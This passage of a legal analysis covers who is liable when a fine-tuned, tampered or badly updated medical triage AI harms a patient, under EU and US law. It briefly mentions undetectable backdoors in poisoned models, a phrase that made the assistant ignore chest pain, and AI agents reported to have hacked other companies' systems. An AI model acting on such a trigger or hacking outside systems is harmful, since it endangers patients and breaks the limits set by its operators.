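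The hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on sprained ankles can become responsible for the result if the provider did not plan for fine-tuning in its first assessment, because only unplanned changes can count as substantial. A provider that sells a fine-tuning service expects customers to use it, but could still assess only the unmodified model and leave the hospital responsible for the fine-tuned one. The European Commission's guidelines should prevent this by requiring such a provider to cover fine-tuning in its assessment.

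After the hospital becomes the provider of its own version, the original provider remains responsible for the unmodified assistant at other hospitals and must help the hospital comply. This help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, all of which Article 25 has listed explicitly since July 2026. The information about failures may be the most useful, since the provider may already know which abilities tend to get worse when customers fine-tune its model.

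A provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That wording suits a general chatbot but probably not the triage system, which was high-risk from the start. A chatbot company might still owe some help under another paragraph of Article 25, which requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and access they will give. That paragraph has no opt-out, and Schnurr finds it unclear how the two paragraphs fit together.

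Schnurr also points out that the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change. If the provider later found a flaw in the original weights, it might not know that the hospital's version had inherited the flaw and needed a different patch.

These duties will apply only when the high-risk rules do, from December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's new liability rules arrive sooner.

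### Claims for a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update in 2027 could bring an older triage assistant under the new rules.

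Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial losses alone. The stroke patient could therefore claim, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a degraded screening tool would have to use other laws.

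Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. For AI, that defence would excuse many of the failures that matter most. The directive removes it if the product is within the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from any of these:

- software, including an update
- the lack of an update necessary to keep the product safe
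- a substantial modification
- a digital service that the product depends on

A manufacturer counts as having control if it can still supply updates, or if it made or agreed to the change. A provider that hosts the triage assistant therefore keeps control for as long as it runs the model.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. That could include a public hospital, since the directive treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. This defence would work for a garage that replaced a car's radio before the brakes failed, but rarely for a hospital that had changed a model's weights, because fine-tuning a model on data about ankles can also change its answers about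 strokes.

But the hospital fine-tuned its model through the provider's own service. If selling that service amounts to agreeing to the change, the modification was within the provider's control, and the provider remains liable to the patient. That could be true even if Article 25 had made the hospital responsible to the regulator. The provider might argue that it only made the change technically possible, which under the directive isn't enough to show consent to connecting another company's component. That argument looks weak when the provider ran the fine-tuning on its own servers and charged for it, but the courts haven't decided this yet.

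### What the patient has to prove

The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the provider refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking legally required logs.

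If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works inside. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, so a signed record of which version rated the patient would help an honest provider. The patient's lawyers could also learn from it that the provider had switched models a week earlier.

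A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence may apply to hidden backdoors, since there may be no reliable way to find one by inspecting a poisoned model. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so on grounds such as public health. Medical AI would be a good candidate, because otherwise patients would bear the losses from the attacks that are hardest to detect.

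Claims also expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period, but a smaller update doesn't. If the assistant went on sale in January 2027 and received only small updates, a patient injured by a faulty update in November 2036 would have about two months to start a claim.

### The duty to supply patches

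The directive makes a manufacturer pay when a missing update causes injury, but it doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes that obligation. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software that customers install. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and generally excludes software offered purely as an online service. So the triage assistant is probably exempt, but a screening tool that a retailer installs on its own computers is covered.

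According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the tool's maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after it is released. The maker must also tell buyers when support will end.

A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, including any that could damage the integrity of important data or functions. These requirements are much better for detecting tampering than the injury-based reporting rule in California's SB 53.

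The Act lets a maker stop patching old versions of its software once it has released a substantially modified one, provided customers can move to the new version free of charge and without paying to adapt their systems. Suppose the retailer has tested version 3 of its screening tool for bias, and the vendor then releases security fixes only for version 4. The retailer must either run a version with known vulnerabilities or switch to one it hasn't tested. "Free of charge" probably doesn't cover the cost of repeating the bias tests.

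A company that substantially modifies such a product and supplies it to others takes over the maker's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. The Act doesn't require customers to install patches, so any duty on a hospital or retailer to do so would have to come from another law or a contract.

### The position in the United States

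The US has no equivalent federal rules, so a patient would mostly rely on state law. Many state courts have held a seller strictly liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change. This rule is easy to apply when an owner removes the blade guard from a lawnmower, but harder when a provider updates its model every month, because the product never takes a final form.

Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has since settled and that courts have refused to extend Section 230 to chatbots. That law protects websites from claims over what their users post. Florida has also sued OpenAI. These cases help people who sue a developer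 over its own product, but they reveal little about who pays after a customer has altered the model.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital and the provider can still blame each other, though, because the law allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

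The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective product, no matter how careful the developer had been, unless a substantial modification caused the harm (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would treat a deployer that made such a modification as a developer (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section*).

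The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters something such as the product's purpose or design, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Fine-tuning through the developer's own service would rarely qualify, so the developer would usually stay liable, much as it might in Europe. Tampering by an outsider wouldn't qualify either, because the attacker isn't a deployer.

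Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (May 2026) doesn't list the bill among the enacted laws. Senators from both parties were still asking for civil and criminal liability in the autumn, after AI agents had hacked other companies' systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### What contracts and insurance change

The EU directive forbids any contract clause that limits or excludes liability to the injured person, but a contract can still affect who pays in the end. Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the triage vendor pays a model developer €150,000 a year, and the developer's faulty update costs a patient €900,000. The patient can claim the whole sum from either company. If the cap is valid and the vendor pays the patient, it recovers €150,000 from the developer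 and loses €750,000.

Whether the cap is valid between the companies depends largely on national law. The directive expressly lets a company that integrates a small firm's software agree to waive its right to recover losses from that firm. That is sensible protection for a three-person firm, but a large developer should not get the same protection through a standard contract with a vendor that had no power to negotiate.

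Contracts matter more when the harm is financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive won't change this because it covers injuries to people but not financial losses. Under the AI LEAD Act, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system would be unenforceable.

A good contract for the triage assistant would assign responsibility for each kind of change to one party, as GSA's draft clause did with its four roles. The provider would answer for its own updates, and the hospital for its training data and for patches it didn't install. The contract would also need to require a shared log of changes, because without one the two sides could argue for years about which change caused the missed stroke. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also suggests using contracts,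 because it isn't always clear who must comply after someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model.

Insurance determines whether a liable company can pay. *‘Rogue’ AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over AI wrongdoing. Some insurers may decline to cover the risk, leaving it with their customers. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

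An insurer could also enforce an integrity condition by covering the hospital only if it installs patches and keeps a log. But the hospital would then lose its cover when a neglected patch had injured someone. A regulator that makes insurance a condition of permission should require the insurer to pay the patient first and recover the money from the careless party later. Compulsory car insurance often works this way.

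### Five causes of failure

The table shows how the EU rules apply to a triage assistant that goes on sale after the high-risk rules take effect. The provider hosts the assistant unless otherwise noted. The patient may also have a negligence claim under national law.

| Cause | Regulatory duty | Who would probably owe the patient compensation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning | The hospital if the change is substantial, otherwise the provider | The provider if it agreed to the change, otherwise the hospital | Whether selling a fine-tuning service counts as agreement |
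| An attacker's tampering | The provider must secure the system | The provider, if a security flaw let the attacker in | **No one is clearly liable** if nobody could have discovered the backdoor |
| The provider's faulty update | The provider, with a new assessment if the change is substantial | The provider, and the developer of the underlying model if the fault is there | **No one is clearly liable** if the provider is insolvent and no other company shares liability |
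| A patch the hospital didn't install on its own copy | The provider must offer the patch, and the hospital must follow the instructions for use | The hospital if it was negligent, and perhaps the provider | Whether the provider is still liable for the original flaw |
| Drift with no change to the system | The provider and the hospital must both monitor it | The provider, if safety required an update that it could have supplied | **No one is clearly liable** if both monitored it properly |

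The attacker is liable too, but the patient is unlikely to find them. Under the directive, the provider owes the same compensation even if an attacker was also to blame. But if the attacker used a stolen hospital password to alter a copy of the system on the hospital's own server, the provider's product may not have been defective. The patient would then have to show that the hospital had been careless with its passwords.

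The provider could still be liable to the patient even though the hospital didn't install the patch. The directive excuses a manufacturer for a missing update if the product's owner failed to install one the manufacturer had supplied. But the phrase that made the assistant disregard chest pain worked from the first day, so the provider can't claim that the flaw arose later. The hospital's failure doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient, although the provider could try to recover some of the money from the hospital. The provider's best argument would be that nobody could have discovered the flaw while it controlled the product.

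Responsibility for drift depends on what caused it. If the hospital renamed a laboratory field and the assistant started receiving blanks, the hospital is the obvious party to blame, though a well-designed assistant would have rejected the blanks. If new treatment guidelines made the assistant's advice unsafe, the provider should have updated the assistant. The directive's main text refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could include retraining, but its explanatory recital is mostly about security patches. If the patient population changes gradually and the hospital and the provider both respond reasonably, a negligence claim may fail against each of them. Lawyers are debating the same problem for AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

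Responsibility is even harder to assign when systems are linked. In Schnurr's surgical hospital, a more accurate risk score from one vendor made another vendor's ward alarm miss patients. The change alone doesn't make the new score defective. The alarm's maker is more exposed to liability, because a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the alarm. The maker also knew that the alarm's thresholds depended on another vendor's score. The hospital may share the blame because it chose to connect the two systems.

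The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted it revived, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was enough. The examples of the uninstalled patch and drift both support reviving the directive, because the AI Act lets a regulator fine a hospital that ignored its duties, but the fine doesn't go to the patient.

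### When the provider is insolvent

If the triage provider has gone bankrupt, the patient can look for another company that shares its liability. That might be the developer of the underlying model, if the model was defective, or the importer, if the provider was based outside the EU. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company, so one that names the bankrupt provider is not liable. If no one else is liable, the directive allows member states to use a compensation scheme, preferably one without public money, but doesn't require them to have one.

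Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains. A hospital that had modified the assistant might therefore escape the lawsuit unless the provider was insolvent, in which case the hospital would become the main target. This is good for patients, but it would make it riskier for hospitals to buy from small companies.

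Bankruptcy also ends the supply of patches. The Cyber Resilience Act obliges a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't require anyone to take over the patching. An integrity condition would then end the hospital's permission as soon as the next serious flaw appeared, even though the hospital had done nothing wrong. A regulator could reduce this risk before granting permission by requiring the provider to deposit the weights and build instructions with a third party, along with enough money for a year of patches.

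### Control or origin

The argument for holding the party in control responsible is that it can prevent the harm. Only the hospital knows which triage notes it used for fine-tuning, and only it can patch its own server. If the original developer had to pay for every customer's mistakes, it would probably forbid fine-tuning or charge far more for it. A developer of open-weight models would face claims over versions it had never seen, and might stop publishing weights.

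The opposite view is that the original developer should be responsible because it has the money and the knowledge. Supporters often compare AI with ordinary products. Senator Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but should have no such right against an AI company, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The comparison is convincing when the developer's own product fails, but weaker when someone else has modified that product.

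A German court recently held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the argument that users can check the answers for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Similarly, a triage provider could not convincingly argue that the nurse should have caught the assistant's mistake if it had sold the assistant as a way to catch what nurses miss.

Holding whoever controls a change responsible for it is the better general rule, but it can be unfair to a customer that can't understand the change's effects. The hospital can choose to fine-tune its model but can't easily know how that might affect the model's safeguards. The developer can study this across thousands of customers. It should therefore have to test how typical fine-tuning affects its model, test each version its own fine-tuning service produces, and warn customers about the results.

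If a developer did this and warned the hospital about a failed test, but the hospital used the model anyway, the developer would have a strong case for making the hospital bear the cost. If the developer never ran the tests, it should share the cost, even though the hospital chose the data. In either case, the patient should be able to claim the full amount from either of them and leave the developer and the hospital to divide it between themselves.
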